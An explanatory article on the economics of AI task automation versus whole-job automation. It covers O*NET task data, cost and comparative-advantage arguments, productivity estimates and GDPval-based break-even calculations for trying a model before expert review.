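# Task automation and whole-job automation: why an AI model can be economically useful without matching the average worker

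## What is a task, and what is a job?

Task automation means a machine takes over one piece of a worker's job. Whole-job automation means machines take over every piece, so the employer no longer needs anyone in the role. Most jobs mix several kinds of work, and a technology that handles one kind well may handle another badly or not at all, so economists usually study automation one task at a time. It also helps to judge an artificial intelligence (AI) model this way, because an employer can use it for one part of a job whether or not it could do the rest.

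The occupational profile *Family Medicine Physicians* lists a family doctor's core tasks, which include treating illness, ordering and interpreting tests, monitoring patients' progress, recording medical histories and examination results, explaining results to patients, advising on diet and hygiene, and referring patients to specialists. Software has started to take over the record-keeping. An AI scribe uses the conversation between doctor and patient to draft the note for the patient's electronic record.

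Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health care institutions, 21 percent of whom adopted an AI scribe, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026). Adopters spent about 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10 percent cut according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, and saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. The study compared adopters with other clinicians over time but did not assign scribes at random, so part of the difference may come from who chose to adopt. Doctors still did everything else on the list. They also still did some of the note-taking, since somebody has to check the draft for invented or missing content, a risk described in the review *Emergency Department-Centered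 Digital Health Transformation*.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work with an identifiable output, such as a patient note, a diagnosis or a draft contract clause. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes tasks from skills, which are a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Skills produce nothing until someone applies them to a task. This distinction matters for automation because an AI scribe can write a usable note without anything like a doctor's training.

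A job is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do and be responsible for. For example, a doctor who signs a note is responsible for its contents, even if another person or an AI model wrote the first draft.

An occupation is broader than a job because it is a type of work that many people do for many employers. In an example from CareerOneStop's *FAQs*, a careers guide, registered nurse is an occupation, while a post as an emergency room nurse at a particular hospital is a job.

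Most research on automation analyzes occupations because the data are organized by occupation. The main American source is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its August 2026 release covers 1,016 occupations and contains 18,838 task statements, each a sentence or so long. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation, based on the 18,796 statements in the previous release. O*NET collects detailed data for only 923 of the 1,016 occupations, so the average among occupations with a task list is higher, about 20. The remaining occupations include military ones and catch-all categories.

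Workers in those jobs and occupational experts rate these statements. O*NET's *Task Statements* page defines a task as "core" if it scores at least 67 percent for relevance and averages at least 3.0 for importance, and "supplemental" if it falls short on either. Each statement belongs to one occupation, so if doctors and nurses both record patient histories, the database holds two statements. Researchers who want to compare them must use a separate list of about 2,000 shared work activities.

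The tasks in the database vary greatly in scope. For the family doctor, prescribing and administering every kind of treatment counts as one task, and so does referring patients to specialists. A model that could do half the tasks on a list might therefore cover much more or much less than half the work. The database also doesn't record how tasks depend on each other. What a doctor learns while taking a history shapes the later diagnosis, but the database lists the two separately.

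### The task-based model of production

In economists' standard task-based model, making anything requires many tasks, and each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. Older models treated labour and machinery as two inputs with fixed roles. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) use a smartphone as an example of the task-based model in *Tasks at work*. Producing one involves designing the phone, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling them, checking quality, managing stock, and advertising, shipping and selling the finished phone. Low-skilled workers, craft workers, robots or some mixture can do the assembly, and that choice doesn't determine who or what does the design.

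The cost that counts is the cost per unit of output. Suppose a worker costs $60 an hour and finishes six documents in that time, which comes to $10 a document. A machine that costs $2 an hour and finishes one document in that time is six times slower, yet each document costs $2. If the documents are equally good, the machine gets the task. (They often are not equally good, and somebody has to pay to find out, which changes the sum considerably.)

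Whether a firm automates a task depends on the price of labor as well as on what machines can do. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots extensively at its Japanese plants but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level. The robots were much the same in both countries. Economists call this comparative advantage, and the relevant price includes the value of whatever else the worker could be doing. A doctor can't see patients while typing, so even a mediocre scribe is more attractive to a busy practice than to an idle one.

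Technology changes which tasks people do and which tasks machines do, and Autor argues that tasks mostly move from people to machines. New kinds of work tend to go to people first, because people can improvise when something unexpected happens. Once the work has settled into a procedure, a machine can often do it more cheaply. At airport check-in, for example, machines took over issuing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped the remaining agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly.

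The model developed through a few papers. Zeira (1998) laid the foundations in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelling an economy that grows as inventions shift work from labour to capital. He found that producers adopt such inventions only in countries where productivity is already high. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used tasks to explain how computers had changed the demand for skills, distinguishing work that follows explicit rules from work that does not. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, focused on two opposing forces: automation displaces workers from tasks they used to do, and innovation creates new tasks in which people have the advantage.

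Both forces show up in wages. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. In a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent. In a group that gained the same share of new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5 percent and hours by 26 percent. The data stop well before the current AI models, so these figures describe robots and conventional software. They show that losing tasks can substantially reduce workers' pay even where their occupations survive.

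### Exposure, assistance and automation

Public discussion of AI and work often confuses exposure, assistance, task automation and job automation. Switching from one to another partway through can be enough to make a forecast wrong.

Exposure is an estimate of whether a technology could do a task or speed it up. Researchers typically read through task statements and judge whether a model could cut the time each task takes. Exposure does not measure whether anyone will use the technology. Every clinician in the scribe study had notes to write, which is an exposed task, but only about a fifth adopted a scribe.

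Exposure can also extend to many occupations while involving few tasks in each. Li and colleagues searched O*NET for tasks that computer vision could help with and identified 420 of them across 263 occupations. That is about a quarter of all occupations but only 2 percent of all tasks, or fewer than two tasks per affected occupation on average.

With assistance, the worker still does the task and does it better or faster. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive at drilling and at nothing else. In their model, such tools don't always benefit the people who use them. If customers want only so many holes, faster drilling means fewer hours of drilling, and the drillers' wages can fall. For that reason, Acemoglu and colleagues object to calling everything that works alongside people "augmenting technology."

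A task is automated to the extent that a machine does work a person used to do. Li and colleagues describe a continuum from no automation, through partial automation, in which a machine does part of the work and a person does the rest, to full automation. If the task is "produce an accurate patient note", the AI scribe partially automates it, because the software drafts the note and the doctor corrects it. If we count drafting and checking as separate tasks, the same scribe has fully automated the first and left the second to the doctor. A claim that AI has automated some percentage of tasks therefore means little unless we know how large the tasks are.

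Automating a whole job requires machines that can do every task in it. Radiologists are the usual example of how much more this can take than automating one task. As Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out, they also weigh scans against patients' histories and sign the reports. The same article quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who hold that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to be done together. If they are right, a firm cannot always remove the tasks a machine does well and leave a sensible job behind. How often firms face this problem is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between doctors and data-entry clerks.

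Jobs can also disappear without whole-job automation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. The economist Gans uses the example of lawyers in *The Last Ten Per Cent* to show that this might not happen. If document review were automated, lawyers could spend their time on strategy and attract more clients with a better and cheaper service. But there could also be less legal work to go round, and firms would then need fewer lawyers even though no machine did a lawyer's whole job. The number of lawyers would depend largely on how much more legal work clients wanted at the lower price.

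### Two meanings of "average human performance"

People often ask whether a model has reached the level of the average human. The question has at least two meanings, and a model can meet the standard under one but not the other. It can mean whether the model does a single task as well as the average person who does it, such as writing a note as well as the typical doctor. It can also mean whether the model matches one person's average performance across all the tasks in a job, such as everything a particular doctor does.

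Here are some invented scores out of 100, for three doctors and a model on four tasks.

| | Notes | Diagnosis | Physical examination | Explaining results | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Doctor B | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| Doctor C | 50 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Average over doctors | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Model | 90 | 85 | 0 | 65 | 60 |

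The model beats the average doctor on notes and diagnosis, but it scores 60 across the whole job, where every doctor scores 75. People could cite this table to argue either that the model outperforms the average doctor or that it falls well short.

Another weakness of the average over tasks is that it depends on how much each task counts. The last column gives all four equal weight. If notes count for half and the other three tasks share the remaining half equally, the model and the average doctor both score 70. On that weighting, the model has "matched human performance" even though it still can't examine a patient. Gans makes the related point that two occupations with the same average exposure can be very different to automate, depending on whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them.

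It also matters whose performance goes into the average. Writing better medical notes than the average adult is a low standard, because the average adult doesn't write medical notes and a clinic wouldn't hire one to do so. It is more useful to compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the task, taking into account what that person costs to employ.

Two claims follow from looking at work this way. First, a model can be worth using even if its average over the whole job is below a worker's, because an employer can assign each task separately. A clinic with the model in the table, for example, could assign it the notes and ignore its score on physical examination. This claim fails where finding and fixing the model's mistakes costs more than the model saves. Second, a model that beats the average worker on many tasks, perhaps most, may still replace no one, because somebody has to do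 the remaining tasks and answer for the result. That may not hold where an employer can combine the remaining tasks from several jobs into one job, or where machines learn to do those tasks too.

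## Why does a model's average matter less than its best tasks?

Suppose a worker's 40-hour week consists of eight five-hour tasks, and the employer is considering two AI models. If the quality of the worker's output counts as 100 percent, Model A scores 150 percent on two tasks and 20 percent on the other six, an average of 52.5 percent. Model B scores 90 percent on all eight.

If a model's work has to be at least as good as the worker's own, Model A frees ten hours a week and Model B frees none, even though Model B's average is much higher. Model A's six bad scores don't harm the employer, because the worker keeps doing those tasks.

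Model B can still win if the standard is lower or repairs are quick. If customers would accept 85 percent, Model B frees the whole week and Model A still frees only ten hours. If the worker can bring each of Model B's outputs up to standard in *r* hours, Model B frees 8 × (5 − *r*) hours, which is more than ten whenever a repair takes less than three hours and 45 minutes. Some outputs at 90 percent need 20 minutes of editing. Others rest on a mistake that means starting again. (This leaves out the time it takes to check the output and find the mistake.)

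The employer also has to know which two tasks Model A is good at. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as the main obstacle to adoption, since users see a model's average score but not its reliability on their particular task. It compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are alternately two and eight meters apart. The average gap is five meters, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the gap beneath them averages 6.8 meters. A walker who will only accept gaps under six meters should refuse to cross without seeing the pylons, even though the five-meter average is within that limit. If the walker can see the pylons, the short spans are still useful. Model A is likewise worth ten hours a week to an employer who knows its strengths, but it may have negative value for one who assigns it tasks at random.

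### The cost rule

Where a machine's work is good enough, comparing costs per unit of output gives a simple rule. An employer should use the machine on a task when:

machine's hourly price ÷ machine's hourly output < worker's hourly wage ÷ worker's hourly output

A machine does a task for less money than a worker if it is cheaper per hour by a larger factor than it is slower. At $1 an hour against a worker's $40, a machine ten times slower does the work for a quarter of the cost, and one 39 times slower still costs slightly less. Speed matters in its own right only if somebody is waiting and the employer can't split the work between several copies of the machine.

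The rule assumes that the machine's output is good enough to use. Forty unusable translations of a contract are worth no more than one, even if they cost very little. Li and colleagues include this requirement in their model of automation by giving each task a required accuracy, which they estimated from a survey of 3,778 domain experts. A machine that is less accurate than this can't take over the whole task, but it may still do part of it.

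The minimum quality an employer requires makes a large difference to how much of a model's output is usable. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the output of 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from O*NET. They judged 60 percent of outputs good enough to use without edits, 49.7 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better than an average worker's. An employer who needs adequate work could therefore use more than twice as many of these outputs as one who needs superior work. The figures pool old and new models, and the sample contains only tasks on which a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10 percent, so they don't measure how much of all work models can do to each standard.

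### Comparative advantage

A machine can be worth using even if the worker is better at every task. Suppose that in an hour a worker can settle five complaints or write ten summaries, while a machine can settle one complaint or write five summaries, all to an acceptable standard. Settling a complaint takes the worker as long as writing two summaries, but takes the machine as long as writing five. The worker therefore has a comparative advantage in complaints, and the machine has one in summaries.

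If the firm has 20 complaints to settle in an eight-hour day, the worker can settle them all in four hours and write summaries for the other four. If the machine writes summaries all day, the firm gets 80 summaries in total. If the machine spends the day on complaints instead, and the worker settles the 12 it doesn't get to before writing summaries, the firm gets only 56.

This argument depends on machine time being scarce. If the firm can rent as many copies as it likes at $1 an hour, handling a complaint costs $1 by machine and $8 by a worker paid $40 an hour, so under the cost rule the machine does both tasks. The worker still has a comparative advantage in complaints, but would have to accept $5 an hour to match the machine's price. There may well always be work for humans, as people sometimes argue from comparative advantage, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work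 will pay a living wage.

### When nobody would have done the work

Often, nobody would do a task if a machine didn't. A small shop may never have paid anyone to translate its website, and a company may have thousands of old documents that nobody has time to index. These businesses can accept much worse output than they could if the machine were replacing a paid worker.

Gans includes the user's next best option in his model. A correct answer is worth *B*, the next best option is worth *B*₀, and using the AI is worthwhile if the expected loss from its errors is less than *B* − *B*₀. Suppose a correct translation is worth $100 to the shop and the cost of running the model is small enough to ignore. If the shop could instead hire a translator for a net gain of $80, the model is worth using only if its errors cost less than $20 on average. If the shop would otherwise have no translation, the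 limit rises to $100. An error can cost more than $100 if the result is worse than no translation, as with a medicine label that gives the wrong dose.

Some of the largest gains may come from work that few people can currently do. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model AI tools that change which tasks workers can perform with their existing skills. They find that productivity across the economy is particularly sensitive to tasks with few workers. If so, a mediocre tool for a task with a shortage of workers could be worth more than an excellent tool for a task with plenty of them.

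### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists commonly use Hulten's theorem to estimate the total gain from automating tasks. For small changes, the gain in output is roughly the affected tasks' share of the economy times the average cost saving on those tasks. If tasks that make up 4 percent of the economy become 25 percent cheaper, output rises by about 1 percent with the same labor and capital, which economists call a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). People keep doing the tasks that a model does badly, so those tasks add zero to the total instead of lowering it as they would lower an average.

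The best-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He put the share of the economy exposed to AI at 19.9 percent and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of the economy. He took an average labor cost saving of 27 percent from early experiments. Since labor makes up about 57 percent of costs, the total cost of each automated task falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.55 percent because the experiments had covered easy, well-defined tasks and he expected smaller savings on hard ones.

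In June 2026, Acemoglu still held to his estimate of about 0.55 percent and said that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). But his savings figure came from studies of very early chatbots. Models have improved a great deal since then, so there is good reason to expect more tasks to be worth automating and larger savings on each.

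Newer estimates are mostly higher, and comparing their inputs shows why. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) follows Acemoglu's method but estimates 1.5 percent by 2035. Arnon counts 40 percent of the economy as exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both started from the same task ratings. Those ratings gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. Acemoglu read the score as 50 percent and excluded these tasks, while Arnon used the category's definition and counted them at 70 percent. Arnon also allows for slow adoption, since only 40 to 50 percent of workers typically use a major workplace technology a decade after it reaches the market.

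Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, got a much higher figure than Acemoglu, mainly because it used a larger saving per task. Both use the same accounting, as the blog post *AI Economics* (2026) points out. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average time saving was about 80 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 27 percent saving in labor costs. Anthropic also enters savings as logarithms, so a task done five times faster counts as 1.6 in the sum, rather than the 0.8 of a simple percentage saving. The result is an extra 1.8 percent a year of US labor productivity, or about 1.1 percent a year of TFP, for ten years.

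That calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts the models within the decade, and it omits the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work outside the conversation. But it also assumes that models never improve, which is too pessimistic. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later reduced the labor productivity figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year to account for tasks on which Claude failed. Bottleneck tasks would lower it further.

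The highest figure here, about 20 percent over ten years, needs the most correction. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets it by multiplying an automatable share of 19.9 percent by a productivity boost of 175 percent and a labor share of 57 percent. This calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent, so it counts every exposed task as worth automating. It also treats the productivity boost as a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker with a 175 percent boost produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labor cost of each unit by 64 percent. Including the 23 percent and replacing 175 percent with 64 percent lowers the result to about 1.7 percent, close to Arnon's estimate.

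Several estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and its economists lie in between. An early one, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the TFP gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projected gains separately for 65 US industries and put the total at up to 0.9 points a year. *AI meets trade* (2026) covers the OECD and G20 economies and finds gains in real income per person of 0.1 to 0.95 points a year, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit a little from cheaper imports.

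Some of these figures are annual and others cover a decade, so the gap between them is easy to misjudge. Here they all are as ten-year figures, with the annual ones compounded and rounded.

| Estimate | TFP gain over about ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.55% |
| Arnon | 1.5% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 2.5–6% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 9% |
| Anthropic, allowing for failed tasks | 6–7% |
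| Anthropic, original estimate | 11% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, as published | 20% |

All of these estimates mainly measure savings on work that people already do. They barely count the shop's first translated website, a new product or faster scientific discovery. Arnon says his projection leaves out new products and effects on innovation. The approximation also becomes less reliable as changes get larger, because a task whose cost falls sharply no longer makes up the same share of the economy. The formula is therefore a poor basis for ruling out very large effects from much more capable models.

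Productivity statistics do not yet show which estimate is closest. In February 2026 the US government cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although the economy had kept growing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson read this as a sign that AI was raising output per worker, Fortune (2026) reported, while another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no trace of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. Output per worker can rise for many reasons besides AI in a year of weak hiring.

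### Does general ability predict usefulness anyway?

One could object that nothing like Model A exists, because models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. If abilities rise and fall together, a model's average should be a good guide to its usefulness.

Models' rankings on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a positive correlation between every pair of the eight benchmarks it examined.

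General scores also predict results on tests designed to resemble paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026 that included four such tests, among them GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. He predicted models' results on each of the four from the leaderboard's other 11 benchmarks. The simple average of those 11 accounted for 77 percent of the variation between models, and a more detailed profile of abilities raised this only to 81 percent. The 11 included the other three work-like tests, which made the prediction easier than it would have been from academic tests alone.

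Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main underlying factor. A general score is therefore probably less useful to a firm choosing between models released in the same month.

A more basic problem with the objection is that abilities can be correlated across models even when each model is much better at some tasks than others. Suppose three successive models score 70, 80 and 90 on drafting and 10, 20 and 30 on negotiation. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, yet the best model is still poor at negotiation. An employer could use a general score to pick the best of the three models, but not to decide which task to give it.

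On text-based work, real models look less uneven than Model A. Mertens and colleagues found that the share of outputs good enough to use ranged from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69.0 percent in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models had improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. These findings partly support the objection, but averages for whole fields can hide large differences between tasks, and the study excluded purely physical work.

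The reason abilities rise together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, in which case a better model should also be better at the obscure tasks in a job that no developer has thought to train for. Or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, in which case those obscure tasks may lag until somebody pays to improve them. The post finds slight evidence for the second possibility. Claude models of the time were unusually good at multi-step computer tasks but not at advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

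A model with a higher general score will usually be good enough at more tasks, so general ability is a good guide to which models are worth trying. It is a much weaker guide to whether a model can do a particular task to the standard an employer needs, and the employer still has to test that on its own work.

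## When does a model that often fails still save money?

A model that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money if checking its work costs much less than doing the work. Suppose a report costs $100 to write and $10 to check, and a model that costs almost nothing to run writes a usable one 30 percent of the time. An employer who tries the model first pays $10 to check every report and another $100 for the 70 percent where the model fails. That averages $80, a saving of $20 a report. If checking cost $40 instead, the average would be $110 and the employer would do better without the model.

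### What GDPval measures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, provides real figures for this calculation. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of their O*NET tasks were digital.

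Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional delivered. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, a technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing the position of every microphone and monitor.

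On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's and chose the better one. Nobody told them which was which, although work by xAI's Grok occasionally included the model's name. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time, so a model's score depends partly on who graded it.

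The test favors models in some ways. The instructions are complete, and the tasks exclude physical work, proprietary software and anything that requires talking to other people. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. (Whole projects, which involve much more of this kind of ambiguity, are a separate matter.)

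### The break-even rate

Patwardhan and colleagues used these results to estimate what happens when an expert tries a model once, checks the output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough. The average cost is:

expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*M* is the cost of running the model, *R* is the cost of reviewing its output, *H* is the cost of having the expert do the task, and *w* is the share of outputs that are good enough. Trying the model first always costs *M* + *R*, plus *H* when the output fails.

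Trying the model first saves money if the expected cost is less than *H*. Rearranging gives the break-even rate:

*w* > (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*

An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes and cost $86. Running the model cost so little that it barely affects the result: for GPT-5, the paper's ratios imply about four and a half minutes and 76 cents. Leaving that out, the break-even rate is 109 ÷ 404, or 27 percent, on time and 86 ÷ 361, or 24 percent, on cost. (Another table in the same paper puts the average task at 9.5 hours and $398, which would lower the two rates to 19 and 22 percent.)

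The published results for four OpenAI models fit the rule. A ratio above 1 means trying the model first beats having the expert do everything.

| Model | Win rate | Time ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o is well below the break-even rate, and using it adds about an hour to the average task. o4-mini is just above the rate and saves very little. GPT-5 lost to the expert on most tasks, yet trying it first cuts the average cost from $361 to $307.

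The break-even success rate depends on the ratio of review time to work time, so it varies widely between tasks. If an email takes ten minutes to write and eight to check against the file, a model has to get it right more than 80 percent of the time. If an analysis takes a week and a colleague can check it in half a day, the model only has to be right more than 10 percent of the time. A firm has to know how long the task and its review take, as well as the model's success rate, to tell whether the model is worth trying.

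### How far the assumptions change the answer

Whether a model that often fails still saves money depends most on what counts as good enough. In GDPval, a model fails a task if an expert prefers the professional's work, but the model's output may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing outputs. The experts rated about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic and another 23 percent better than the professional's work. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker.

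An employer who needs only acceptable work would therefore have to redo about 18 percent of GPT-5's outputs instead of 61 percent. The expected cost falls to about $151, less than half the expert's cost. This figure is rough because it assumes the second group of experts was right.

The formula also assumes that the expert starts from scratch after every failure, but often the expert can repair the draft. If every failed draft could be repaired for half the cost of doing the task, the total would be at most $268, made up of $87 for the model and the review and $181 for the repair. Trying the model would then save money even if every draft needed repair.

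Firms often review people's work too, and the $361 doesn't include that cost. If a supervisor's check of the professional's version would also cost $86, using the professional costs $447 in total, and the break-even rate on cost drops to about 19 percent.

Other omissions favor the model. GDPval's experts wrote detailed instructions, but the formula leaves out the work of writing them. Someone who would otherwise have done the task alone has to write down what they already know. If that takes half an hour, the break-even rate on time rises from 28 percent to about 36 percent, including GPT-5's running time.

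Using averages can also overstate the savings. Models in GDPval did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer, so they fail most often on the tasks that take longest to redo. Suppose half of a firm's tasks take two hours and the model succeeds on 50 percent of them, while the other half take 12 hours and it succeeds on 28 percent. Applied to the averages of seven hours and 39 percent, the formula gives 4.3 hours of redoing per task, but the true figure is 4.8 hours. The difference of about half an hour is most of the 44 minutes per task that GPT-5 appeared to save. A firm can avoid some of this error by applying the rule separately to short and long tasks.

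### Why review caps the savings

If nobody checks the output, GPT-5 does the average task for 1/474 of the expert's cost, which Patwardhan and colleagues call the naive ratio. Expert review makes the savings much smaller, even with a perfect model. If *w* were 100 percent, the expert would never have to redo a task, but review would still cost $86. The total would be about $87, or roughly a quarter of the expert's cost, and the work would be at most about 3.6 times faster.

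Making the model cheaper hardly helps, because it accounts for less than a dollar of the bill. Making it more accurate helps until few failures remain. After that, a firm can save much more only by checking less or checking more cheaply, which is far easier for some kinds of work than for others.

Some failures are quick to spot. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts complained of missing content in 5.4 percent of GPT-5's outputs and broken formatting in 5.1 percent, but factual errors in only 2.2 percent. A reviewer can reject a presentation with overlapping text in a minute, but may need the full 109 minutes to find a wrong number in a good-looking spreadsheet, and might never find it.

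Formatting errors are also easy to reduce. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a general prompt to convert its documents to images and inspect them before finishing, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Each point saves 1 percent of *H*, or $3.61, so a prompt that a firm writes once could save about $18 more per task.

### Is it worth trying again?

If the first output fails, the expert can ask the model for another before giving up. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that an expert who keeps asking until GPT-5 succeeds would cut costs by a factor of 1.63, compared with 1.18 for a single try. With GPT-4o, repeated tries cost more than a single try, and nearly twice as much as having the expert do the work.

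If the chance of success stays the same after a failure, the break-even rate is the same for one attempt or many, because each attempt costs *M* + *R* and has a chance *w* of saving *H*. But a failure is usually evidence that the task is hard for the model, so a second attempt may not be worth making even if the first was.

In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39 percent of tasks and always fail on the rest. One try would still save $54 a task. A second try on the other 61 percent would never succeed and would cost about $87 each time, or $53 averaged over all tasks, which would erase almost the entire saving. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the estimate can also be biased against retrying, because an expert can improve the prompt after seeing what went wrong and gets quicker at reviewing the same task. A second try therefore makes most sense when the expert can tell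 the model what to fix.

### What newer scores imply

Models have improved a lot since the original paper. GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the professional in 70.9 percent of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

These figures count ties as successes. The paper defines *w* as the share of outputs that experts rated better than the professional's, but the 39.0 percent it uses for GPT-5 is much closer to OpenAI's later figure for wins and ties (38.8 percent) than to its figure for clear wins (35.5 percent). Counting ties makes sense here because nobody needs to redo a model's work if it is as good as the expert's.

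The choice used to make little difference, because experts called only about 3 percent of GPT-5's comparisons a tie. That share rose to 21 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The following table applies the formula to the newer scores, with *H* at $361 and *R* at $86. OpenAI put the cost of running GPT-5.2 at under 1 percent of the expert's cost, so the table uses $3.61 for GPT-5.2 and assumes the same for GPT-5.5.

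| Model and measure | *w* | Expected cost | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, clear wins | 35.5% | $320 | $41 |
| GPT-5, wins or ties | 38.8% | $308 | $53 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, clear wins | 49.8% | $271 | $90 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties | 70.9% | $195 | $166 |
| GPT-5.5, wins or ties | 84.9% | $144 | $217 |

On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 makes the average task 2.5 times cheaper, against a limit of about four times. Review accounts for most of the remaining cost. Halving review time would save $43 a task, while eliminating every remaining failure would save $55.

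The table assumes that review always takes 109 minutes, which may be wrong because that figure comes from experts grading older models' work. Review could take longer if better models make fewer obvious mistakes and reviewers have to look for subtle ones, or less time if firms come to trust the models and check less. Time savings are smaller than cost savings. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times faster than the experts, which means it takes up to 37 minutes per task. At 37 minutes, trying the model first would cut the average time per task from 404 minutes to about 263.

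More recent scores can't go into the formula because they don't measure how often a model matches a professional. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) launch page, from July, gives results only on GDPval-AA, a version of the test that the company Artificial Analysis runs. This version compares models with each other and ranks them by Elo rating, the system used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, and the next two models were within ten points of it. The scale sets another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so a rating of 1866 implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 82 percent of comparisons with that model.

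The best current models probably beat GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent, though a newer model isn't always better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the test. Astra also took about half as many steps per task.

### Rare but serious errors

A few very expensive mistakes can cancel out the savings from thousands of good outputs. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs rated about 3 percent of them catastrophic, meaning using them would be harmful or dangerously wrong. Examples included insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

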